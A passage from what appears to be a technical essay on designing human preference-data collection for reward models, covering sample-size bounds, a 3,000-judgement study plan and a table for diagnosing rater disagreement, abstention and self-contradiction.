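On MultiPref, the dataset with four annotators per pair, response times didn't help, even though Kaufmann and colleagues compared them only within the same annotator and between texts of similar length. They suggest that the times were uninformative because annotators also had to rate the strength of their preference, judge separate qualities and give reasons. A simpler task might produce better data, but there is no good evidence yet that response times help with long answers.

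Ranking comparisons by the level of agreement among the four annotators worked better, raising accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3 percentage points. But agreement measures strength of preference only if people disagree because the answers are close. In World 4, this method would treat two groups with firm, opposite preferences as a single population with a weak preference.

### A design for 3,000 judgements

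Saravanan and colleagues give sample sizes that guarantee the right action with a chosen probability. Let Γ be the smallest distance between the true values of τ and α and their thresholds, Q the number of pairs and δ the acceptable chance of any wrong action. For each pair, it is enough to have

- (32/Γ²) ln(6Q/δ) repeats, each with two answers from one rater
- (128/Γ²) ln(6Q/δ) anonymous choices
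- (2/Γ²) ln(6Q/δ) judgements with the option to abstain

For a single pair with Γ = 0.15 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 6,809 repeats, 27,236 anonymous choices and 426 judgements with the option to abstain. These counts are conservative because they must suffice in the worst case. In World 1, about 125 raters who each answer twice would estimate τ to within 0.15 about 95% of the time, and their answers would also provide μ. Even this is too many judgements to collect for every pair in a dataset, but measuring abstentions clearly takes far fewer judgements than measuring persistent disagreement.

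A developer with a limited budget should therefore measure averages over many pairs. The rule about disagreement still holds, because averaging the difference over pairs gives half the average τ. One possible design starts with 500 random pairs of a single kind, such as requests for household advice:

1. Two raters judge each pair, and one of them judges it again at least a week later. This takes 1,500 judgements. If the pairs are like the rice example, it measures the difference between the two kinds of disagreement to within about 6 percentage points.
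2. A new rater judges each pair with an option to abstain. This takes 500 judgements and measures the share of abstentions to within about 4 points.
3. The developer spends the last 1,000 judgements on whichever explanation looks most likely.

These margins depend on having many raters, because the results would be less reliable if a few people each judged hundreds of pairs. Every record should include a rater code, the session, the order of the answers and the response time. Echenique and colleagues note that standard alignment datasets don't yet include response times, although they take almost no effort to log.

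| Result of the first 2,000 judgements | Use of the last 1,000 | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Raters disagree with each other much more than with themselves | Clarify the instructions, point out factual errors and ask again | If the disagreement remains, personalize where that is appropriate, or choose openly whose preference to follow |
| Many raters abstain | Offer separate buttons for "equally good", "can't compare" and "don't know" | Record ties as ties, find better-informed raters for "don't know", and avoid forcing incomparable answers into one ranking |
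| Raters often contradict themselves but rarely abstain | Have one rater judge each pair twice, in separate sessions, with the same description of the user's situation | If they now contradict themselves less, give the reward model the situation as input or have the system ask the user; if not, collect more judgements per pair and allow for slips in training |

More than one row may apply, because an average can combine different kinds of pairs. An average τ of 0.21 could mean that every pair is mildly divisive, or that a quarter of them are like World 4 and the rest have no persistent disagreement. Comparing topics may show which is the case. If the developer picks the most divisive pairs for closer study, new raters should judge them, because some will have looked divisive only by chance.
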